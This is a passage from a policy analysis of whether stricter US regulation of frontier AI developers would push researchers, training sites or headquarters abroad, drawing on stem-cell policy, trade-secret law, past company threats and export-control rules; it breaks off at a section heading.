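American rules on embryonic stem cells restricted research directly. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them destroys a human embryo. *Expand and Regularize Funding for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2012) explains that a 1996 law barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal funding for work on existing stem-cell lines, but not on new ones. States and private donors could still fund work on new lines. Some states banned or restricted it, while California's voters approved $3 billion for it in 2004.

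Aaron Levine, a policy researcher at Georgia Tech, surveyed stem-cell scientists and compared them with biomedical researchers in less controversial fields. The comparison matters because young scientists often move regardless of policy. His paper *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* found that stem-cell scientists were relatively mobile, particularly in restrictive states, and strongly preferred states with permissive policies. His 2012 paper, *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists*, confirmed that preference, at least for the field's early years.

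*Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive policy also helped predict which foreign countries stem-cell scientists preferred. But China appealed mainly to scientists of Chinese origin even though its rules were permissive, so permissive rules did not outweigh everything else about living in a country.

Most of this work measures preferences. Publication records, which track actual moves, show that the major changes in the law had a minor but noticeable effect on where stem-cell scientists moved, and that the research shifted toward supportive states. Some scientists went abroad, including Roger Pedersen, a prominent researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who left for Cambridge, England, in 2001. But a scientist in a restrictive state could usually avoid its restrictions by moving to California.

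AI researchers would not have that option under a federal law. A limit on capabilities could be more restrictive than the stem-cell policy, since it would ban certain work nationwide, whoever funded it. The small number of stem-cell scientists who emigrated may therefore understate how many AI researchers would leave because of such a limit. Most utility-style rules would not restrict what researchers study, and the stem-cell case gives little reason to expect researchers to emigrate because of those rules.

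### Foreign offices and working in one place

Google DeepMind is the best evidence that frontier research can happen outside the United States. It began in London in 2010 and has kept its headquarters there since Google bought it in 2014. Its teams in London and California work together on the Gemini models. According to Semafor's *Reports* (2025), its presence has helped make London a center for AI safety research. Google could move more of its research to London by changing where it advertises jobs.

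Other American developers have less research abroad. Meta opened a laboratory in Paris in 2015. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had offices in several European and Asian cities, but many of these mainly handled sales, customer support or government relations. Their main research offices abroad were in London and Zurich. Such offices can lose their researchers quickly. OpenAI opened its Zurich office in late 2024 with three researchers from Google DeepMind, and Meta hired all three about half a year later.

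Research teams also work less well when their members are far apart. Glennon notes that companies have spread manufacturing around the world but still do most formal research near their headquarters, partly because people pass on unwritten knowledge best in person. Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu studied about 20 million scientific papers and 4 million patents, and found in 2023 that teams whose members worked far apart were less likely to produce breakthroughs. Other economists have found that software engineers who sit near their teammates get more comments on their code, which helps beginners most.

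Neither finding comes from a frontier AI laboratory. Teams that work at a distance may also differ in ways that are hard to measure, and video calls are much better than they were for most of the period the papers cover. DeepMind has done frontier research from London for years, but it built that team over more than a decade, near several strong universities. A developer that opened a laboratory in Abu Dhabi to escape an American rule would probably be less productive at first, even if it could persuade some of its best people to go.

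If a rule applied only to training sites, staff might not have to move. Researchers in San Francisco already start and monitor training runs in Texas or Indiana over the internet, and they could do the same with a site in the Gulf. Dispersed staff would be a bigger obstacle if the rule applied to workers, for example to anyone in the United States who worked on a training run. A developer would then have to move the team too to escape the rule.

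A developer that asked its staff to move abroad would risk losing many of them to nearby competitors. The risk would be greatest if the rule covered only some developers, because the others could offer the same work in the United States. If the rule covered every developer in the country, staff who wanted to do the restricted work would have more reason to follow their employer.

### What a person can take along

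A researcher who leaves a firm takes skills and experience, while the firm keeps its code, data, computing power and model weights. American trade-secret law is meant to maintain that division. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It doesn't cover an employee's general skills, even if the employee acquired all of them at the firm's expense.

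In AI research, it is hard to separate a firm's trade secrets from a researcher's general knowledge. A researcher isn't allowed to copy a file of training settings, but one who remembers that an approach failed can quietly avoid it at the next job, and the old employer will probably never find out. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a firm can sue over secrets that someone has taken or is about to use, but a court can't use that law to stop a person from taking a job merely because of what the person knows.

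Contracts do little to stop researchers from leaving firms in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. Employees agree to keep information confidential and to give the firm rights to their inventions, but the state won't enforce most clauses that bar them from working for a competitor, including a foreign one. British courts will enforce such clauses if they are reasonable, and DeepMind has reportedly used them to keep some departing staff away from competitors for up to a year. A researcher who moved from San Francisco to London might therefore find it harder to change employers.

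Stealing trade secrets is a crime, and the penalties are higher when the theft benefits a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was working with companies in China. He had copied files, which left evidence. Prosecutors would find it much harder to prove that someone had carried an idea abroad in their head, or to arrest a suspect who had already left.

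A few departures can be enough to create a foreign rival. Several researchers at Meta's Paris laboratory helped build its first Llama language model, released in February 2023. That spring, two of them and a former DeepMind researcher founded the French company Mistral, which released a competitive model in September. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before founding Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. Losing even 2 percent of researchers a year can therefore matter, depending on who leaves.

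Foreign rivals depend less on researchers from the United States than they once did. Hoover Institution (2026) found that more than half of the 356 researchers who wrote the main papers from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had never held a position outside China. Keeping every researcher in the United States would not have prevented DeepSeek's rise.

Trade-secret law doesn't stop a firm from moving its own knowledge abroad. The firm can teach its secrets to employees in a foreign office as long as it keeps them confidential, although export controls may restrict some transfers of technology and model files. If Google moved a project from California to London, it could take the code, the records of failed experiments and the working habits of a whole team, while people who emigrated on their own could take only what they remembered.

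### More valuable knowledge and fewer people

Recent progress in AI has made this knowledge more valuable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more to the recent growth in capabilities than more computing power has. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each.

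A team that knew Anthropic's methods could train a comparable model at a site that several countries could host. An H100 chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At the lower rate, 100,000 of them would finish 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days and would need about 131 megawatts, roughly a tenth of the power of Colossus 2. Huawei's Horinger data center would take about five weeks if it ran as efficiently.

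Besides the final training run, though, developers run many experiments to find better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A team that left with the latest methods but few chips could match the current frontier for a while and then fall behind.

The speed of progress also limits how long an emigrant's knowledge stays useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with methods six months newer than a competitor's needs about 60 percent less computing power to get the same result. Someone who brings those methods to a new employer is very valuable on arrival, but if the old firm keeps improving at the same pace, it will have a six-month lead again half a year later. A firm that moved its whole research operation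 would not have this problem.

AI is also doing more of the research. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If a developer could do the same work with 100 researchers instead of 1,000, it would have to persuade far fewer people to move and could pay each of them much more.

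This would make it easier for a firm to relocate but harder for its former employees to compete with it. Researchers who quit would lose access to the firm's unreleased models, which by then would be doing much of the research. Like their new competitors, they would have to rely on models that anyone can buy or download. A firm that moved could take its models with it, if the law allowed. But those models need many chips to do research, so the firm would depend less on how many people followed it and more on how much computing power it could get abroad.

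## What AI firms have threatened and what they have done

AI firms have often warned lawmakers that strict rules would drive the industry away. Such warnings are weak evidence because firms can easily make them without intending to leave. For example, if 10 out of 100 firms would leave over a certain bill, and those 10 and half of the other 90 threaten to leave, only 18 percent of the firms making threats mean it. Firms' actions once a rule is in force are better evidence.

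### OpenAI and the European Union

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Eight days later he said that the EU's draft AI Act would overregulate the industry and that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. On May 26 he wrote that the company had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

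Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the law, responded to the threat by saying that the law's rules were not negotiable, and a member of the European Parliament accused American companies of blackmail. According to The Decoder (2023), OpenAI probably never planned to leave a market of more than 500 million people to Google. Altman's threat also concerned sales in Europe. OpenAI did its development in the United States, so it had little development to move out of the EU.

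At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and OpenAI still sells in the EU. It also signed the voluntary code of practice that goes with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code but has also stayed in the EU.

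### California's two safety bills

In 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and an outside auditor. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on August 21 that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. The consulting firm Encina Advisors predicted that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or move away (CalChamber, *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which publicized the prediction, led a coalition against the bill.

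Wiener called this a "tired argument", because the bill applied to any developer that served Californians, wherever it was based (Fortune (2024)). A firm would therefore have gained little by moving to Texas. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

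A year later Newsom signed a lighter bill by Wiener, SB 53. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and employees who report dangers get legal protection. Developers must also report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Wiener dropped the requirement for outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI had concerns. In a letter that August, OpenAI (2025) asked readers to imagine the Space Race with California's aerospace industry slowed by regulation, and argued that the state should build on federal and global safety arrangements.

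Investment figures show no sign of an exodus from the San Francisco Bay Area. Companies there received 52.6 percent of the world's investment in AI start-ups in 2023, according to CalChamber, and 60 percent of AI funding in 2025, according to Çelebi's *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025* (2026). The share may not have risen, because the two figures come from different counts. CalChamber's count implies a world total of $52 billion for 2023, while Çelebi's source gives $65 billion.

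SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In the first five months of that year, San Francisco companies raised $252 billion in venture capital, more than twice as much as in all of 2025 (The Real Deal, 2026). But a few huge deals can dominate that total, and companies can spend the money elsewhere, such as on data centers in Texas. Office leases are better evidence of where people will work. Tenants leased 6.4 million square feet in the city in the first half of 2026, putting it on course for its busiest leasing year since the 1990s, and AI start-ups drove much of the demand. In *AI Boom Drives Office Leasing Surge in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the property firm CBRE, which profits from such leases, expected further growth.

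These figures are evidence against the idea that any AI safety law would drive AI firms out of California. They don't refute the forecasts about SB 1047, which would have required much more of developers. In an interview a month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*). The figures also aren't evidence about training sites, because California's developers were already training their largest models in other states.

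### OpenAI's promise to stay in California

OpenAI reportedly considered leaving California in 2025 for a different reason. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were investigating its plan to turn its business into a for-profit company, and investors had given about $19 billion on the condition that the change went through. According to Bisnow, the Wall Street Journal reported in September that executives had discussed leaving the state as a last resort if regulators blocked the plan. OpenAI denied it.

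On October 27 the attorney general agreed not to object, and OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California. The agreement, published by the California Attorney General (2025), also requires 21 days' notice before any move. The promise to stay is a weak guarantee because it is subject to the directors' legal duties to the company and its mission. But the agreement suggests that a firm can offer to stay in exchange for a regulator's approval, and that a state can ask it to. If the Journal was right, OpenAI considered moving over a decision that put $19 billion at risk, but apparently had not done so over reporting duties.

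### Colorado

Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, such as those about jobs and health care. PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026) reports that, by a chamber of commerce count, the state had lost jobs at 98 companies since 2019, or about 14 companies a year. The count began five years before the law passed and includes companies that considered Colorado but chose another state. Governor Jared Polis said that far more companies were arriving than leaving.

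The best-known departure is that of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software and moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in early 2026. Palantir had described Colorado's AI law in securities filings as a possible burden on its business, and the law may have contributed to the move. But the company had left California for Denver only six years earlier, so it can evidently move its headquarters easily. It also stayed in the United States, and it would still have to follow the Colorado law when it did business in that state.

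Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado instead, arguing that the law was unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April. By early May, before the law had taken effect, legislators were considering a narrower replacement. Brianna Titone, one of the original law's sponsors, called the talk of relocation a scare tactic.

### Why staying under these laws proves little

Threats may have influenced which laws passed. Wong (2025), in *STATE YIELDS ON AI LAWS*, reported that technology companies had threatened to leave California unless politicians dropped restrictive AI rules. Activists thought this had worked, because politicians weakened or abandoned several proposals and Newsom vetoed a bill to make companion chatbots safer for children. The companies also lobbied and advertised heavily, so it's hard to tell how much the threats contributed. If lawmakers withdraw the bills that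 firms object to most, the remaining laws will mostly be ones that firms can tolerate, so few firms would leave even if some of the threats had been sincere.

The laws that passed are also much lighter than utility regulation. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. In the Carnegie model, a price rule that cut revenue by 5 percent would cost the owner of a single 100-megawatt data center about $850 million over the site's life. No frontier developer has yet had to choose between accepting a burden like that and moving abroad.

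### The open-weights letter of July 2026

On July 24, 2026, 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the French company Mistral, signed an open letter about open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run on their own machines. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" that would harm competition or push innovation abroad (Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026)). Hindustan Times presented the letter as a warning about regulation in general, but the signatories did not discuss licences for AI companies or price controls, and none of them threatened to leave.

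The immediate cause of the letter was Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in mid-July, according to The State of AI. It performed nearly as well as the best American models, and policymakers in Washington began to discuss restrictions on Chinese models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interpreted the letter as an attempt to stop the government from banning or limiting open-weight models on safety grounds.

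More than 270 companies and organizations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) by August 3, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic. Many signatories had a commercial interest. Fortune (2026) pointed out, for example, that wider use of open models would help Nvidia sell chips. The signatories' warning is still plausible for the rule they had in mind, because if American developers could not release open models, users abroad would probably download Chinese ones.

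### Products that firms withheld from Europe

When AI firms have objected to European rules, they have often released a product late or left it out of the EU.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
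| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that can read images | September 2024 | Licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU | Data protection |

Apple's delay of AI features in the EU is the case most relevant to utility-style oversight. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to let competitors' products work with their own, much like the interconnection rules for telephone companies. In June 2024, Apple argued that opening its new AI features to competitors' products could endanger users' privacy and security, and it withheld the features from the EU. European iPhone owners got most of them about five months after Americans did.

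Delays like these hurt customers, but delaying a product's release is different from moving its development abroad. Apple, Google and Meta had developed these products mostly outside the EU, so they had little development work there to move. European law may also be only part of the reason for the delays, since companies often release products in stages while they add languages or computing capacity.

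### Training outside Britain

*Getty Images v Stability AI* shows what can happen when a country's copyright law covers only training done inside that country. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in the English High Court in 2023, claiming that the London company had copied millions of Getty's pictures to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022. British copyright law allows such copying without permission for noncommercial research but has no general exception for commercial training.

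During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its main claim, which concerned training, because it had no evidence that any of the training had taken place in Britain. Stability had trained the model on rented Amazon computers in the United States. Getty still argued that Stability had broken the law by bringing the finished model into Britain. In November the judge rejected that argument, ruling that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the pictures. Getty won only a limited trademark claim over images in which the software had reproduced its watermarks. In December the judge let Getty appeal the ruling on imported models.

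A company based in London could train a model abroad and offer it in Britain without facing a British ruling on whether the training was lawful. An American limit on training would have the same gap if it applied only to training done in the United States.

Getty's case against Stability does not show that British copyright law caused Stability to train its model outside Britain. Amazon had a large supply of suitable chips in the United States, and that alone could explain the decision to train there. Training there also exposed Stability to American copyright law, and Getty sued it in the United States as well.

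### Manus in Singapore

Manus comes closer than any of these firms to moving abroad because of regulation. It makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Manus launched the agent in March 2025. That summer it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

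American law restricts investment in Chinese AI companies, and leading American developers don't offer their models in China. Moving to Singapore let Manus take money from American investors and use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü*. The Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that start-ups also move to Singapore because its rules on exporting technology and data are looser than China's.

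On December 29, 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the AI startup Manus for about $2 billion. Meta said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its operations in China. In January the Chinese government opened an investigation, during which it reportedly barred Manus executives from leaving the country (The Online Citizen, *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry*, 2026). On April 27 the government prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. Meta replied that the deal had complied fully with the law (Chan, Leung and Chan, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

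Meta yielded and sold Manus back to Tencent and other earlier shareholders in August (Caixin, *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). On September 1, Manus announced that it was independent again, with its founders in charge (Global Times, *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*).

China's planning agency did not explain its decision. Zhou thinks the agency looked at where the technology, the engineers and the data came from, and treated Manus as a Chinese business wherever it was based. The move to Singapore may even have hurt Manus, because officials could see it as an attempt to evade review.

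Manus moved its headquarters and much of its work out of China within months. It could move quickly because it relied on other companies' models and didn't need a large training site of its own. OpenAI or Anthropic would have far more to move. After Manus left, the Chinese government could still stop its founders from selling it to an American company, which greatly reduced what they gained by leaving. An American administration would need its own legal grounds to do the same.

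### When AI firms ask for rules

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading AI developers were asking for regulation. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a watchdog for frontier AI. In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended "rules of the road" for AI against David Sacks, who accused him of wanting the equivalent of a department of motor vehicles (Fortune, 2026). In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were all calling for safety measures, according to *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026).

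AI firms that support regulation may be worried about what their models could do. Their staff see new models before anyone else does, and a developer that slows down alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't. A law that binds every developer removes that risk. Anthropic's record partly supports this explanation. The company endorsed California's SB 53 and cautiously backed SB 1047, both of which covered its own models.

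Critics suspect that the leading firms want rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's warnings about its own technology were also meant to attract investment and "privileged regulatory status". In a television interview, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei about the charge that his warnings were "safety theater" and good for business (Reason, 2025).

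Amodei answered the charge of favoritism by pointing out that the rules he had supported either had a threshold for training spending or applied only to the most advanced models. This is a good answer for small start-ups but a less convincing one for a competitor just behind the leaders, which would have to meet the same requirements with less money. Developers of open-weight models have a further problem because they cannot recall a model after people have downloaded it. Amodei said he wanted rules that left room for these models.

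Firms can be both concerned and self-interested, and they may like regulation in general better than any particular bill. Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, but within 16 months OpenAI had objected to both the EU's draft law and SB 1047.

A firm that wants mandatory testing, whether out of fear or because it would hurt competitors, is unlikely to leave the country over it. But these requests were for safety rules, and a firm that welcomes safety inspections could still fight a price ceiling or an order to split up its business, the parts of utility regulation that would cost it the most.

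## Whether the United States could stop firms leaving, and whether leaving would escape the rules

An AI firm that decided to leave the United States over a price ceiling or a breakup order would still need the government to allow it. In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (Redwood Research, February 2026), Anders Woodruff argues that the president could block a leading developer's departure without asking Congress, and probably would. If he is right, threats to relocate give these firms little bargaining power.

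Woodruff argues that a firm trying to escape American control entirely would have to move its chips, money, model files and staff abroad, because the government could use anything left behind as leverage. He says that existing law lets the president stop the chips, money and files from leaving, that the firm would fall behind its competitors without them, and that a president would have strong political support for stopping the move.

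### Chips

Export controls require a government licence before listed goods or technology leave the country. A firm that ships its own chips to a foreign data center is exporting them, even if it doesn't sell them. The Commerce Department can change the controls quickly, because export rules are exempt from the public comment period that most federal rules must go through. Its July 2026 rule on chips for the United Arab Emirates took effect four days before it was officially published (Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026)).

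A frontier developer could not get around a ban by smuggling chips. Woodruff notes that smugglers often move a few thousand at a time, while the developer would have to move millions.

A firm willing to wait might not need to move its old chips. Owners replace chips about every four years, so the firm could let its American machines age and buy new ones for a site abroad. TSMC makes most of the best chips in Taiwan, and they could go to that site without entering the United States. But American export law also covers many foreign-made chips whose makers used American technology, and the Commerce Department kept that control in force worldwide in November, according to National Law Review. The firm would then need a supplier outside American control, and Huawei, one such supplier, can't meet demand even in China.

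A developer that moved its headquarters to Europe could keep its computing power by continuing to rent American data centers, but American officials could still order those data centers to cut it off. A rule that covered training in the United States would also still apply, because the developer would still be training there.

### Money, model files and staff

To restrict the movement of money, Woodruff relies mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. After declaring a national emergency, a president can use it to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Presidents have used it to impose sanctions on Iran and to restrict American investment in Chinese chip companies. Violators can go to prison.

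A departing firm would almost certainly need a foreign bank, landlord or business partner, so its transactions would usually involve a foreign interest. IEEPA also requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least largely from abroad, which is harder to show when an American company is reacting to an American law. Woodruff expects that frontier AI outside American control would qualify, since presidents have interpreted the condition broadly. In February the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, but he thinks that matters little here because tariffs are taxes. He is probably right, since the law was written to block transactions, though no court has ruled on a case like this one.

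The legal argument that the United States could stop firms leaving is weakest for model weights. Woodruff writes that moving a firm's intellectual property would be illegal, but no standing export control covers weights, so the government would first have to issue an order. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. A firm that copied its weights abroad before any order might not have broken the law, but it would still need chips to run them.

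The government has even less power to keep people in the country. Woodruff accepts that staff could leave with their private savings, but doubts that what they remembered would be enough to compete with their former firms. A few people can start a serious foreign company, as Mistral's founders did after working at Meta and Google DeepMind, and the United States did not try to stop them. Woodruff thinks the government would respond much more strongly if many people left suddenly than if a few left at a time.

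Export law can also restrict what Americans do abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for Americans supporting advanced chip production in China, and some companies pulled American engineers off that work. A similar rule for AI would need its own legal basis and would be much harder to defend if the engineers were working in Canada.

### The June order against Anthropic

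Four months after Woodruff's essay, the government used export controls against a frontier developer. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Fable and Mythos models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, as Kahn (2026) reported. The government revoked the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert.

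The order is good evidence for Woodruff's claim that the executive branch can act quickly and alone. The government never published the letter, and Anthropic complied within hours.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that letting a customer use software remotely was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. A pending bill would give the department power over remote access, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq. This suggests that the department did not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada challenged the order but dropped its suit after the government lifted it (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

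The government would have a somewhat stronger case against a firm that was leaving, because copying a model file to a computer in another country is much more like an ordinary export than answering a foreign user's question is. But officials would still have to show that the file was technology the law allows them to control.

Courts have disagreed about how far the government can go against an AI firm in the name of national security. In a separate dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, the administration banned the company's products across the government and labeled it a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that these measures were unlawful retaliation and denied the company due process (FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). But in September a divided appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon was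 justified in excluding Anthropic's models from its supply chain (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). A departing firm might also win in court, but few investors would pay for a move without knowing whether a judge would allow it a year later.

### Whether a president would stop a firm

Woodruff compares a frontier developer leaving the United States to Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. He expects the news would stay on front pages for weeks and raise fears that other firms would follow. In its AI plan of July 2025, the White House called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative", and members of both parties in Congress have voted for limits on chip exports.

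The government has often let American AI technology go abroad, which is a reason to doubt that it would stop firms leaving. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped Biden-era limits on chip exports, and hours later Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Saudi Arabia, according to Capacity's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. In January 2026 the administration began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). Diplomacy can also delay enforcement. President Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary may have put off restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump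 Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

Woodruff replies that chip sales earn money for American companies, while a developer's leaving would mostly benefit another country. The government can also tighten chip exports later, but it can't easily make a company come back. This is a good answer for a firm that moves abroad entirely, but a much weaker one for a firm that builds more of its data centers abroad each year, since its American shareholders, chip suppliers and headquarters staff all benefit from that growth.

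Woodruff expects gradual moves to cause a substantial backlash as well. The UAE rule from July is evidence against this, because it made such moves easier by letting eight American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. But IBTimes UK reported after the November elections that Trump wanted to ban American firms from building data centers abroad, so American policy could reverse within months.

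Much would depend on the president. An administration that had fought for utility-style oversight would have a strong reason to defend it against firms that tried to leave. A later president who disliked the law might let them go, or cite their departure as a reason to repeal it.

### The export rule of November 2026

A new rule on advanced AI chips took effect on November 19. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they can't legally buy at home. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress estimated rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

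The Commerce Department now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center abroad that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which is less than a hundredth of the number in a large training cluster. Companies can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked sites, because it applies to their combined capacity. The requirement also covers companies based in Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds no exception for data centers that American companies run.

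The rule separately requires licences for chips going to certain countries, and here an American parent company makes a big difference.

| Destination | Recipient with an American headquarters or parent | Other recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Canada and most of Europe | No licence | No licence |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil, Indonesia, Thailand | No licence, but the supplier must report monthly | Licence, decided case by case |
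| UAE | No licence for eight named companies and their subsidiaries | Licence, except for government agencies and two approved companies |
| China | Licence, usually refused for the best chips | Licence, usually refused for the best chips |

The table assumes that the site does not provide much computing to companies from China or the other embargoed countries. The Commerce Department chose the five countries in the second row because it considers them likely routes for diverting chips to China, and it can add more. If a recipient in the UAE still needs a licence, the department reviews the application with a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Anthropic was not among the eight American companies approved in July, though other companies can apply.

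The two approved Emirati companies are G42 and its affiliate Core42. Their approval expires on April 6, 2027, and they will have to apply again if they have not become American companies by then (Federal Register). G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, so the United States is using access to chips to bring a foreign AI company under American law.

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025. That rule would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere and sorted countries into tiers. It would also have controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so repeal changed little in practice.

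Though rescinded, the Diffusion Rule offers one model for limiting how much computing power American firms hold abroad. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that a company could get a general authorization to build in most of the world if it accepted limits on where it put its computing power. An American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the United States and a group of close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group.

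### What the rule does to Woodruff's argument

The November rule makes it easier to move training sites than Woodruff's essay suggests. An American developer needs no licence to send chips to Canada or Finland, which are among the most attractive locations in the Carnegie model. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that sites in Europe can still acquire American chips for ordinary customers. The developer could also build in Malaysia if its supplier filed the reports. The share of its computing that it can hold abroad is no longer limited, and no standing control covers its model weights.

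Repealing the weights control matters less than it might seem, because the old threshold would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, and the June order showed that the government can impose a licence on a particular model by letter.

Moving a headquarters abroad has become riskier. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Singapore could lose the exemption for American companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, and possibly its approval in the UAE. It would then need licences from the US government for new chips. But a firm that remains American can build abroad and keep its favorable access to chips.

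Woodruff's main conclusion still seems right for a firm that tries to escape American control entirely, because the president could quickly change the November exemptions and use other powers. But the essay should not reassure anyone who expects new construction to move abroad gradually, since American export law mostly allows that for now. WilmerHale doubts that the Commerce Department has authority for every part of the November rule, particularly the parts on remote access, but those doubts don't affect the department's power over chip shipments.

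### Moving the legal seat

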